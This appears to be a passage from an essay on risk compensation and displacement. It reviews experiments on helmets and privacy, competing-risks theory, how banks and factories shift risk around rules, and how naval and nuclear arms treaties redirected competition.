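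The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about sensation-seeking, and the difference was larger than in the balloon game. The questionnaire is supposed to measure personality, which shouldn't change much when someone puts on a helmet. Participants completed it only after putting on the headgear, so the helmet group may by chance have included more thrill-seekers from the start.

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the result with 40 people and a different game. In each round, players chose between two gambles that each paid 5.5 cents on average. One always paid either 11 cents or nothing. The other was safer and varied from round to round, from 10 cents or 1 cent at the riskiest to 6 cents or 5 cents at the safest.

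Players with helmets did not take more risk overall. They chose the riskier gamble about half the time however safe the alternative was, while the control group's choices depended more on the alternative's safety. When the alternative was at its safest, the helmet group chose the riskier gamble 49% of the time, compared with 26% for the control group.

Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as indifference to risk. Someone who wasn't paying attention would also choose each gamble about half the time. They argue against this explanation because the helmet group rated the safest gamble as less appealing than the control group did. But the helmet group could have been quite distracted by their headgear, since they wore a helmet over a shower cap over an electrode cap, while the control group wore only the electrodes. Helmet wearers did not report feeling safer or score higher on sensation-seeking.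 They showed less of a brain signal that the researchers associate with self-control, but across all 40 people this signal was not significantly related to risky choices.

Researchers have also failed to replicate another finding that reminders of protection encourage risk-taking. Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported nine studies in which reminders of God made people take more risks, supposedly because they expected divine protection. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated two of those studies with 1,104 participants in total and did not find the effect. The helmet result could still be right, but one experiment with 80 people and a mostly unsuccessful replication are a weak basis for predicting behavior outside a laboratory.

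### Privacy controls

Privacy settings are a closer analogy to a narrow rule because they protect people from only part of the danger. Users can decide what information to release, but they have much less control over what other people do with it afterwards. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested whether control over release makes people careless about how others might use the information.

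In one experiment, researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about matters such as stealing, lying and drug use. Some students read that answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. The others had to tick a box to give permission, either once for all their answers or separately for each one. Students with boxes allowed the researchers to publish more, and those with a box for every question allowed the most. The boxes added little real control, since anyone could skip a question.

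The researchers also asked one group for permission to publish their age, gender and country of birth, which would make them much easier to identify. Everyone agreed, and they were no less willing to publish sensitive answers than students whose personal details would stay private.

An earlier experiment tested the reverse, with 132 students who answered questions for a profile on a new campus website. The researchers told some students that their profile would definitely appear, and others that a random half of the profiles would. Random selection halved the chance of exposure, but students in that group answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the other group.

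Perhaps the students saw less point in completing a profile that might never appear. Brandimarte and colleagues reply that the difference was larger for intrusive questions than for harmless ones, and that these students wrote about as much as the others in response to open-ended questions. Both findings make a simple lack of effort less likely.

In another experiment with 200 students, some learned that faculty members could also see the profiles. This made students more reluctant to answer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but had much less effect when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues suggest that thinking about the release of their information distracted students from who might read it.

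Under this explanation, people attend to the danger they can control and neglect the one they can't, whether or not they have a taste for risk. If this is right, reminding them of the neglected danger might make them more careful, but a reminder wouldn't remove the insured man's reason for taking his bet in the lawsuit example.

The experiments measured what people disclosed, not any harm that followed, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the safety benefit was offset. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for how much the students should have revealed. Their explanation assumes that people who worry less about privacy disclose more. Masur and Ranzini repeated three other well-known privacy studies and replicated most of the effects, but they did not find this link. If anything, people with more concerns disclosed slightly more. Since both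 dangers concern the same personal information, the results are better evidence about closely related dangers than about unrelated ones.

### Competing risks

A man whose heart disease will kill him at 60 gains nothing from preventing a cancer that would kill him at 70. If a doctor treats the heart disease, preventing the cancer could give him many more years. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, base their theory on this fact, which they put as "an individual cannot die twice". They argue that people don't waste effort on less immediate causes of death, but invest in their health until the risks from different causes are about equal.

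The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose a woman has a 0.80 chance of surviving danger A and an independent 0.90 chance of surviving danger B. Her chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. If she takes more care over B and raises her chance of surviving it to 0.91, her overall chance rises to 0.728, a gain of 0.8 percentage points.

Suppose that a new treatment raises her chance of surviving A to 0.95. The same extra care over B now raises her overall chance from 0.855 to 0.8645, a gain of 0.95 percentage points. Care over B is therefore worth about 19% more to her than before (0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19). She would lose the benefit of the treatment only if she became so much more reckless about B that her chance of surviving it fell from 0.90 to about 0.76.

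Protection against one danger can make protection against another more valuable, an effect called complementarity. If a vaccine protects a child from measles, for example, a mosquito net offers that child more expected years of life, so the parents have more reason to buy one. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that people who judge health programmes only by their effect on the target disease may greatly underestimate their benefits. They list measles vaccination and malaria prevention among the programmes that people usually judge this way.

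It is hard to test this theory by checking whether parents take more care after a vaccination campaign, because a clinic that vaccinates children may also give advice or hand out nets, and that may be why the parents changed their behaviour. The theory predicts a response even if parents receive only the vaccine.

Complementarity also depends on certain conditions. Fwu-Ranq Chang, an economist at Indiana University, extended the model and found that some health investments can become substitutes when those conditions fail. A tight budget could plausibly have that effect, since a family that spends more on one kind of protection has less money for the others.

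The 19% figure also depends on danger A being enormous. The woman from the first section who drives and climbs had a 10 in 100,000 yearly risk of dying on the road. If driving became perfectly safe, being careful while climbing would be worth only about 0.01% more to her, so she would have no practical reason to change how she climbs.

### Which effect should be larger?

The two theories lead to opposite predictions because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when both dangers strike. Background risk matters when one person bears both losses, as when the man loses his lawsuit and his bet, while competing risks matter when one loss makes the other irrelevant, as death does. We should therefore expect protection against a ruinous but survivable loss to make people bolder, and protection against a high chance of death to make them more careful.

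Protection against one danger can make a person more careful about some risks and bolder about others. For example, a farmer who gets free treatment for a disease that might otherwise have killed or bankrupted him has more reason to fix the brakes on his truck, because he can expect to live longer. He also has more reason to try a risky new crop, because if it fails, he is less likely to face ruinous medical bills as well.

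Human extinction and an irreversible loss of control to AI resemble death in this respect, since nobody could then suffer or prevent the next catastrophe. So a government that removed a large chance of one such catastrophe would have more reason to prevent the others. But the theory only covers what further precautions would be worth, and governments often fail to take worthwhile ones.

Both theories predict that protection against a small danger will have almost no effect on unrelated activities. Priming and inattention could still have an effect, because neither depends on how much danger the protection removes. They are therefore the most plausible way for an ordinary safety measure to make people bolder elsewhere, but the evidence for them comes from small experiments with games and questionnaires.

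Direct evidence from daily life is even scarcer. Gamble and Walker wrote in 2016 that earlier research had looked for risk-taking only in the same domain as the safety measure. Their own study looked in a different domain, but its participants faced no physical danger, and the insurance and privacy studies are about money and information. US states adopted seat-belt laws at different times, so researchers could check whether climbing accidents or drownings rose in each state afterwards. But if the effect is as small as the two economic theories imply, even a nationwide study would probably not detect it.

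## Do firms move risk to wherever a rule does not reach?

Firms often do, and the evidence is better than for individuals because banks and factories have to report much of what they do. A rule makes one way of doing business cost more than another, so the usual result is displacement rather than true risk compensation. American banks after 2008 may have shown both at once.

### Measured and unmeasured work

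The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. For example, a school can pay teachers for their pupils' test results, but it can't easily pay them for making pupils curious. If a teacher's time is limited, each hour she spends making pupils curious reduces her bonus, because she could have spent that hour raising their test results.

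A simplified version has two tasks. Let *a* be the effort she puts into the measured task and *b* the effort she puts into the unmeasured one. Suppose the total cost to her is ½a² + ½b² + kab, where k (between −1 and 1) describes how the tasks interact. If k is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. If k is negative, it makes the other easier. She earns p for each unit of effort on the measured task and gets q, perhaps in pride or reputation, for each unit on the other. She does best when one more unit of effort on either task costs her exactly what it brings in:

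a + kb = p
b + ka = q

Solving these gives b = (q − kp) ÷ (1 − k²), so a higher bonus p reduces unmeasured effort whenever k is positive.

If k is 0.5 and the reward for each task is 1, the teacher puts 0.67 units of effort into each. When the school raises the reward for the measured task to 1.5, her effort on that task doubles to 1.33 and her effort on the unmeasured task halves to 0.33. If k is −0.5, the same raise increases her effort on both tasks, from 2 to 2.67 on the measured task and from 2 to 2.33 on the unmeasured one.

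Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage when the usual theory recommends bonuses. When tasks compete for effort, a strong incentive for the measured task can do more harm than good, so the employer may prefer a weak bonus or none. A regulator who can fine a firm for one danger but not another has a similar problem, but dropping the fine may be unacceptable if the danger she can measure kills people.

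### How a bank can keep its ratio and take more risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors are in danger only once it is gone. Regulators therefore set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, after multiplying the value of each asset by a risk weight for its class. In a simple scheme, the weight is 0% for government bonds, 50% for mortgages and 100% for business loans.

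Suppose a bank holds $500 million of each. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 250 + 500 = $750 million. If it has $60 million of capital, its ratio is 60 ÷ 750 = 8%, the minimum under the 1988 Basel accord, which was the first international accord on bank capital.

Each of the bank's business loans has a 1% chance of default this year, and the bank loses half the money when a borrower defaults. The expected loss is 0.5%, or $2.5 million. The bank now swaps these loans for others with an 8% chance of default, which raises the expected loss to 4%, or $20 million. Both sets are business loans and count in full, so the ratio stays at 8% even though the expected loss is eight times as large.

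The bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which may well cover the $20 million it loses on them in a normal year. But if defaults triple in a recession, the new loans would lose $60 million, which is all of the bank's capital, while the old ones would have lost $7.5 million. The bank has broken no rule, because replacing safe business loans with risky ones doesn't lower its capital ratio the way replacing mortgages with business loans would.

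During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, the US government invested $205 billion in banks through its Capital Purchase Program. In *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2014) collected banks' applications to see what happened to those that got help. These banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, mostly within the same asset class. Their capital ratios improved, but their risk of default rose.

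In a 2012 working-paper version, Duchin and Sosyura compared approved banks with similar banks that the government had refused. The approved banks' ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to the others, but their default risk rose by 21.4%. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large for the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to the refused banks, although they did not lend noticeably more. They also bought more risky securities and held less in safe ones such as Treasury bonds.

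The government didn't choose banks at random, and it may have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this by using banks' local connections to members of the House finance committees. Banks with these connections had a better chance of approval, and the method assumes that the connections were otherwise unrelated to how much risk a bank took. The results were similar.

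Some banks were approved for the money but never took it, and they increased their risk about as much as the banks that did. They had no new capital to offset, so Duchin and Sosyura think approval itself led banks to believe that the government would probably rescue them again. That is moral hazard, a form of compensation proper, so this is not a pure case of displacement. The capital rules may explain why banks took the extra risk by making worse loans and not simply more loans, but the study can't show how much the rules mattered because it has no comparison group of banks without them.

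### Keeping the risk and moving the loans

The years before the crisis offer a clearer example of displacement. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied conduits, companies that banks set up to hold loans and securities outside their own accounts. A conduit typically bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off. It funded them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt that usually came due within 30 days. It then sold new paper to repay the old, and the bank promised to step in if nobody wanted to buy the new paper.

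The bank in the example would need $80 million of capital to keep $1 billion of business loans on its own books, but at most $8 million if it put them in a conduit and backed them with a "liquidity guarantee". Such a guarantee was supposed to cover a shortage of buyers for the conduit's paper but not bad loans, because the bank didn't have to pay once the assets were in default. In practice, banks defined default so narrowly that the paper almost always came due before the assets counted as in default, so the bank had to cover bad loans too.

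The amount of this paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Growth had stalled in late 2001, when US accounting authorities began to review such arrangements after Enron collapsed. It resumed in late 2004, shortly after bank regulators confirmed the low capital charge. A boom in mortgage lending could explain much of that timing, but not which banks took part. Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of liquidity guarantees, but not of "credit guarantees", which gave investors nearly the same protection without saving the bank any capital.

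Regulators in Spain and Portugal required banks to hold as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on their own books, and Acharya and colleagues found that no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored a conduit. These are only two countries, but Spain had a large housing boom, so its banks had mortgages they could have put in conduits.

US banks also had to meet a leverage test, which compared capital with total assets and ignored risk weights. A bank could exclude a conduit that the test would otherwise have counted by selling only the conduit's expected loss to an outsider. Past default rates were very low, so the expected loss was tiny. An industry group estimated that the notes used for this purpose came to about 0.1% of conduit assets. Most large US banks did this, and they kept the risk of much larger losses.

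In August 2007, investors became worried about the mortgages behind the paper and stopped buying it. The banks then had to honour their guarantees. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got their money back, and only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. If the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, as Acharya and colleagues assume, the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion.

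So the banks kept the risk of the loans they had moved off their books. That risk may even have grown, because the conduits depended on investors lending again every few weeks, and many ran into trouble at the same time. We can't calculate an offset share from these figures, since nobody knows how much the banks would have lent, or with how little capital, if there had been no capital rules.

### From air to water

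The US Clean Air Act gives factories a similar choice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common air pollutants, and if readings at one monitor in a county exceed a limit, the state has to reduce air pollution there. A plant can comply by installing a wet scrubber, which sprays water through the exhaust, but it then has dirty water to get rid of. One power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over its smoke put the waste into a nearby river.

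Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, tested whether this is common, using the toxic emissions that large plants report to the EPA. Regulated plants increased emissions into water by 105%. When a typical plant came under regulation, unregulated plants owned by the same firm increased emissions into the air by 11%.

In a 2016 working-paper version, Gibson also estimated that regulated plants cut their air emissions of particulates (fine dust and soot) by 38%. The percentage increase in water pollution is much larger, but plants in the data emit about six times as much into the air as into water. A plant that starts with 600 pounds going into the air and 100 into water would cut its air emissions by 228 pounds and add 105 pounds to its water emissions, for an offset share of 0.46 by weight. This figure is rough, because not every plant emits into both, and a pound of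 lead in a river does different harm from a pound in the air.

The working paper makes a similar calculation for plants with the same owner. The average regulated firm had 1.4 regulated plants, which together cut their air emissions by 4,772 pounds. It also had about 21 plants in the same industry in counties that met the standard, and these together emitted 2,740 pounds more, an offset share of 0.57. The calculation used an earlier estimate that the other plants' emissions rose by 13%. With the published estimate of 11% and everything else unchanged, the share would be about 0.49. The offset in harm was probably smaller, because the other plants were in counties with cleaner air and, on average, about a third as many people.

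*Intrafirm Leakage*, a CESifo working paper on the same Act's ozone rules, finds an offset share of about 1 once it also counts plants that firms moved out of regulated areas. These shares are larger than those for seat belts or masks. That isn't very surprising, since a driver who takes more risk also endangers himself, while a firm that moves its pollution to another county mostly endangers other people.

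### Why an earlier study found little shifting

Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, found no evidence that the Clean Air Act led the iron and steel industry to shift pollution from air to water or the ground between 1987 and 1997.

Greenstone compared counties that had exceeded the limit with counties that had not. But regulators concentrate on the area around a monitor that shows a problem. In Gibson's data, plants within about a kilometre of a monitor that showed pollution above the limit cut their air emissions sharply, while plants farther away in the same county did not measurably change. A county-wide average therefore combines a few plants that had a reason to shift their pollution with many that did not.

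*Did the Clean Air Act Amendments cause the remarkable decline* (Greenstone, 2004) offers some support for this explanation. Greenstone found that classifying a county as failing the sulphur dioxide standard led to only modest reductions in that pollutant, and he generally couldn't rule out that it had no effect. If the classification hardly changes firms' air emissions, we shouldn't expect it to change how much they discharge into rivers.

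The studies also measured change differently. Greenstone used the yearly growth rate of emissions, and Gibson used their level. Suppose a plant cuts its emissions by 40% in its first two regulated years and keeps them there for another eight. The level is 40% lower, but the average growth rate over the ten years is only about −5% a year, which is much harder to detect.

When Gibson applied the older methods to his own data, the estimated cut in air emissions shrank from 38% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the method, and county-wide regulation had no detectable effect on other kinds of pollution. So the choice of method can account for most of the disagreement. Greenstone's result may be right for the average plant in a regulated county, while Gibson's describes the plants that regulators put pressure on.

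There are still reasons to be careful with the 105% estimate. Gibson chose his cut-off of 1.07 kilometres based on where the effect on air emissions disappeared. With some other cut-offs, water emissions still rise, but not by a statistically significant amount. His estimates for primary metals, which include iron and steel, are also rather odd. Water emissions rose by 219% but air emissions fell by only 4%, so it isn't clear what the plants were substituting away from. However, each industry has few regulated plants, and a check on plants with no air emissions found almost no change in their water emissions, as expected.

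Regulators may also cause part of the increase. *Regulating Air Pollution at the Expense of Waterside Regulation* suggests that because state agencies have limited resources, stricter enforcement of air rules may leave less for enforcing water rules. Like the teacher with the bonus, the agency would be putting more effort into one task and less into another. Plants might then pollute rivers more because inspectors came less often, even if cleaning the air had created no extra waste.

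### When a rule improves what it does not cover

In the multitask model, a negative k means that work on one task makes the other easier, as can happen when the two share equipment. Scrubbers that power plants install to remove sulphur dioxide also catch some of the mercury in the smoke, so a rule on sulphur also reduces unregulated mercury emissions. But the same scrubbers can increase another unregulated danger, dirty water in the river.

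Using less of a dangerous material is more reliable than limiting one kind of release, because it leaves the plant with less to release by any route. Gray and Shadbegian's *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance* notes that air and water releases are highly correlated in many industries. If the correlation arises because some plants use more of a chemical than others, a limit on one kind of release may reduce both. But large plants also emit more of everything, which would produce the same correlation even if plants could easily divert waste between air and water.

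Gibson also found decreases in land or water pollution in some industries. Regulated metal plants cut the pollution they put on their own land by 78%, and utilities cut the water pollution they sent off site by 85%. But the utilities also put almost six times as much pollution on their own land as before, so they may have moved much of their waste rather than reduced it.

Staff and managers can also carry their attention to safety from one task to another. An engineer hired to get a company's air permit may also notice a leaking drain. But people who merely comply with a rule may not apply it more widely. Among the delivery drivers mentioned earlier, only those who chose their own goal became more careful in other ways.

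*Payout Restrictions and Bank Risk Shifting* models a rule that limits what a bank can pay its shareholders. The rule keeps more of their money in the bank, where they can lose it, which should make them more careful about the bank's loans. But in the model, shareholders can also respond by choosing riskier assets, so the rule does not necessarily make the bank safer overall.

### When to expect displacement

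Firms are most likely to move risk when they have a close substitute that the rule doesn't cover. A conduit was almost a perfect substitute for a bank's own balance sheet, since the bank could hold the same loans there and bear the same losses. *Intrafirm Leakage* found the strongest effects in industries whose goods are easy to trade, where a firm can make the product at one plant and sell it near another. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave a close substitute if arms companies could sell much the same software for a use the ban did not mention.

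Accurate measurement of the activity a rule covers makes the rule work, but it can also encourage firms to move risk elsewhere. A rule that nobody can enforce gives firms no reason to move anything, as in the parts of a failing county that are far from the monitor. When the measure is precise, a firm knows exactly what it has to change and can improve the number without reducing the danger, as with the banks that had better capital ratios and worse loans.

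The remaining condition for firms to move risk is that nothing limits the total. Under emissions trading, the government caps the total emissions of a group of plants and lets them buy and sell permits, so one plant can pollute more only if another pollutes less. *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (Legal Planet, 2022) describes a review which concluded that such schemes have generally reduced emissions, with only limited evidence that pollution became concentrated in particular places. Plants in one southern California scheme cut their emissions by 20% compared with plants outside it.

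A limit on the total works only if it covers all of a bank's assets and accounts for their risk. The leverage test was such a limit, but banks found a way to leave the conduits out. Even if they hadn't, the test would have missed a swap of safe loans for risky ones, because it measured only the dollar amount. Spain and Portugal more simply required the same capital for the same loans wherever a bank put them. That stopped the conduits, but it would not have stopped a bank from making worse loans within the same class.

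## Have past arms limits pushed competition into other weapons?

In several well-known cases, states that limited one weapon went on to build more of another, but it is harder to show that the limit was the reason. Gibson could compare regulated factories with unregulated ones, but there have been few major arms treaties, and the countries that signed them usually had most of the weapons being limited. States also tend to give up weapons they no longer want or can't afford, so they might have switched to other weapons without a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that historians struggle to judge whether a negotiation succeeded because they have few documents from key participants such as the Soviet Union.

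A treaty probably explains less of another weapon's growth if that weapon was already spreading before the treaty, and more if the weapon took a form that makes sense only because of the treaty's wording.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, gives estimates from 1919 of how many capital ships each navy would have by 1923–24 if it completed every authorised ship. Britain would have 43, the United States 35 and Japan 22.

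The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race to build capital ships. Britain and the United States could each keep about 525,000 tons of them and Japan 315,000, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start a new one for ten years. Under the American plan, which the final treaty followed closely, the United States would scrap 30 ships totalling 846,000 tons, half of them old and half still under construction, and keep 18 totalling 501,000 tons.

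The treaty limited cruisers, the smaller warships that navies used to protect trade and police colonies, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but it did not limit their number. Hall writes that Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, thought Britain's empire required many cruisers even if other countries had few. The wartime allies were not yet competing in smaller warships and had plenty left over, so negotiators found it easy to leave them out.

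By 1928 the allies were competing to build large, heavily armed cruisers. According to Hansard (1928), the record of the British Parliament, the British Empire had completed seven 10,000-ton cruisers, was building six more and had plans for another three. The United States had completed none, but it was building eight, and the Senate was considering a bill for 15 more. Yet the total number of cruisers of all sizes had fallen since 1914, from 112 to 51 in the British navy and from 35 to 32 in the American one.

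Hall thinks the treaty limits determined the heavy cruiser's design almost entirely, because designers wanted the most powerful ship they could build that would not count as a capital ship. Without the limits, navies would probably have built cruisers in a wider range of sizes, so the cluster of ships at 10,000 tons is good evidence that the treaty influenced their choices.

However, the negotiators had picked a limit that suited ships their navies already wanted. *Treaty Cruiser* argues that Britain's Hawkins class had already set the standard for long-range cruisers before the treaty, and that the limits suited the United States. The Americans had also built no cruisers during the war and had few modern ones, so they had a reason to build some anyway. The treaty probably made the cruisers larger and the race faster, but there would likely have been a race without it.

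Even if the treaty was the reason for all of the American heavy cruisers, they would have replaced only part of the tonnage it removed. The 23 cruisers that the United States was building or considering would have totaled about 230,000 tons, compared with 846,000 tons of scrapped capital ships, for an offset share of 0.27. The share would be higher if we left out the old ships, which the navy would soon have retired anyway.

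Tonnage is also a poor measure of danger. Hall notes that heavy cruisers were of little use in the Second World War because they were designed for gunnery duels, and few took place. Aircraft carriers mattered far more. The treaty capped carriers too, but during the pause in battleship building they were the only ships over 10,000 tons on which naval architects could try new ideas. Better aircraft would have made carriers important even without the treaty.

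The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, usually called the London Naval Treaty, allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. It also capped the tonnage of light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. As a result, according to Hansard (1930), Britain dropped three heavy cruisers it had planned, and Japan gave up the new ones it had been expected to build. The United States would complete 15 instead of 23 before 1936, with an option on three more.

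Hall credits the London treaty with holding British and American cruiser fleets almost level for four years, after both countries had come close to a race that would have taken them well above its limits. But France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits, and warships under 600 tons remained exempt. Italy, Japan, France and Britain all designed small warships to take advantage of that exemption.

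### Launchers and warheads

In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines) but did not limit the number of warheads. By then, engineers had developed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

The American Minuteman III missile carried three warheads. The United States eventually put 550 of these missiles into silos, which gave it 1,650 warheads instead of the 550 that single-warhead missiles would have provided, without increasing the number of launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles a few years after SALT I.

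SALT I can't have started the race to add warheads, because the United States had successfully tested the multiple-warhead Minuteman III in 1968 and begun deploying it in 1970. Multiple warheads were meant partly to overwhelm missile defences, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, strictly limited. The superpowers kept adding warheads even though they had lost one reason to do so. The simplest explanation is that SALT I allowed a race already under way to continue.

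The limit on launchers may still have sped up the arms race somewhat. Once neither side could add launchers, putting more warheads on each missile was the obvious way to threaten more targets. *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that American officials expected to benefit from this. Defence secretary Melvin Laird told President Nixon privately that under the agreement the United States could stay ahead cheaply by making its Minuteman missiles more accurate. The limit also did not cover air-launched cruise missiles.

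The extra warheads were arguably more dangerous than extra launchers would have been. If it takes two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, an attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up two missiles for each one it destroys, so striking first leaves it worse off than its rival. But if every missile has three warheads, two missiles carry six, enough to destroy three enemy missiles and their nine warheads. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

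The superpowers did not agree to count warheads directly until START I in 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, an average of 3.75 warheads per missile or bomber. Their earlier attempt at a broader agreement, SALT II, failed in the US Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to Maurer, conservatives also objected to SALT II because it did not limit the size of Soviet missiles, which could carry more warheads than American ones.

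The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 left a similar gap. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not sea- or air-launched missiles with the same ranges. Maurer describes rapid American progress on those. The United States had already been developing them, but in this case the choice of what to limit seems to have been deliberate, since it had better ships, aircraft and bases than the Soviet Union and preferred to compete in those areas.

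### Nuclear tests above and below ground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Negotiators had started with a ban on all tests, but dropped it partly because they could not agree on how to detect underground tests. The United States then moved its testing underground and continued until 1992. Of its 1,054 tests in total, 839 were underground and 215 were in the atmosphere or under water.

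Some of these took place before the treaty, as American scientists had been testing underground since 1957. The United States carried out nearly 100 tests of all kinds in 1962, just after a three-year pause. For the rest of the decade it carried out roughly 40 to 55 a year, which was still more than in most years of the 1950s. So the treaty may have slowed testing a little, but it didn't stop the development of new warheads.

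Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the treaty was for. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout over uninvolved people, while underground tests contained most of it. The offset share was close to 0 for fallout from the countries that signed. It was much higher for the number of tests, although we can't calculate it without knowing how many tests there would have been without the treaty.

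France and China did not sign the treaty, and their testing gives a rough idea of what might have happened without it. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, so the superpowers might also have continued for years. But France moved its tests underground without joining the treaty, so other pressures, including protests from countries downwind, could eventually have ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests too. The superpowers may also have needed these tests less by 1963. Maurer notes that the Soviets agreed to the ban only after they had caught up with the Americans in atmospheric testing.

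Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In 1974, the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force.

The Cuban Missile Crisis and the fear that many more countries would get the bomb gave the superpowers reasons to sign both the partial test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the ban may not have led to these later treaties. It may have helped by showing that the superpowers could reach an agreement and keep it. Either way, the sequence shows that a narrow treaty doesn't necessarily prevent a wider one.

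### Blinding lasers

A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It seems to have pushed little competition into other weapons. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors, but they already had good reasons to do so. They can also use "dazzlers", which disrupt a person's vision temporarily, and American troops later used them at checkpoints in Iraq. If the ban encouraged this, it moved armies towards a less harmful weapon.

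The ban also came before blinding lasers were in wide use. No army relied on them, and soldiers could still use rifles. The protocol is a weak test of displacement because armies had little to replace. They might well have left such weapons alone without a ban, although governments probably wouldn't have negotiated one if they had thought the weapons were useless.

### Do limits reduce rivalry or only redirect it?

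*The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims people have had for arms treaties, which it calls disarmament, stability and advantage. The same shift into other weapons can look like a success or a failure depending on the aim.

People who want disarmament believe that arms industries and military interest groups help cause war. They often accept a narrow treaty if it looks like a step towards a broader one. For them, the race in heavy cruisers was a setback, but the London treaty was a sign that the process was working. They might judge SALT I more harshly, because the number of warheads kept growing for years.

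People who want stability see weapons that reward whoever attacks first as more dangerous than others. They would worry about multiple warheads on land-based missiles but much less about missiles on submarines, which an enemy can't easily find. They tend to distrust partial treaties, which can leave the dangerous part of a technical problem uncontrolled. Critics reply that states often can't tell which weapons are destabilising.

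People who want an advantage may welcome displacement if the competition moves to where their side is stronger. Maurer argues that the United States used arms control in this way throughout the Cold War. The ABM Treaty held back Soviet missile defences when Congress would not pay for a comparable American system, while American research continued. START I required the Soviets to halve their heavy missiles, a type the United States did not have.

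Maurer's evidence shows that American officials hoped to gain an advantage, but some of it comes from officials trying to win over sceptics. Laird needed senators' support for the treaty when he promised a Senate committee in 1972 that research on missile defence would continue "vigorously", so his private remarks to Nixon are better evidence. But the Soviets signed too, presumably because they thought the agreements served them. Both sides could have gained from spending less or from a lower risk of war, but they couldn't both have gained an advantage over the other.

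The money that arms limits save can end up funding other weapons. *Arms Control and Arms Race* counts savings among the benefits of arms control because a government can spend them on security in other ways, as well as on public welfare. For example, a government that no longer has to pay for battleships may have more money for aircraft. This is close to the windfall version of risk compensation, and it doesn't require hostile intent.

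Some critics doubt that arms control does much good. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that people generally expect too much when they hope it will improve relations between rivals. The naval treaties offer evidence on both sides. Hall finds that they failed to end naval rivalry but let Britain give up its supremacy at sea to the United States with little friction. But in Japan, many naval officers and nationalists resented having a lower limit than Britain and the United States, and the London treaty set off a constitutional crisis.

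Arms limits can redirect a rivalry into other weapons, but they can also reduce it between countries that have little reason to fight, or make a dissatisfied country angrier. Counting ships or warheads doesn't measure either of the last two effects.

### What separates the cases

| Treaty | What it limited | What grew | Already under way? | When states closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Capital ships | Heavy cruisers | Partly | 1930 |
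| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests above ground and under water | Underground tests | Yes | Treaty opened in 1996, not in force |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Warheads per missile | Yes | 1991 |
| INF, 1987 | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Air- and sea-launched cruise missiles | Yes | Never |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Little, apart from some use of dazzlers | Partly | Never |

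Competition shifted most when the substitute did nearly the same job as the restricted weapon or test. A second warhead on a missile could destroy a second target about as well as a second missile could, and it needed no new silo. Underground tests gave weapon designers much of the information they had got from tests in the air. A heavy cruiser could not replace a battleship in a major battle, but it was useful for protecting trade, and the treaty did not limit how many a country could build. Banks' use of conduits followed much the same pattern.

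When an arms limit pushes countries toward a substitute, the substitute's danger matters as much as its usefulness. Nuclear testing moved almost entirely underground, yet people downwind were much safer. Putting multiple warheads on each missile was just as effective a substitute for building more missiles, but it gave each side more reason to strike first.

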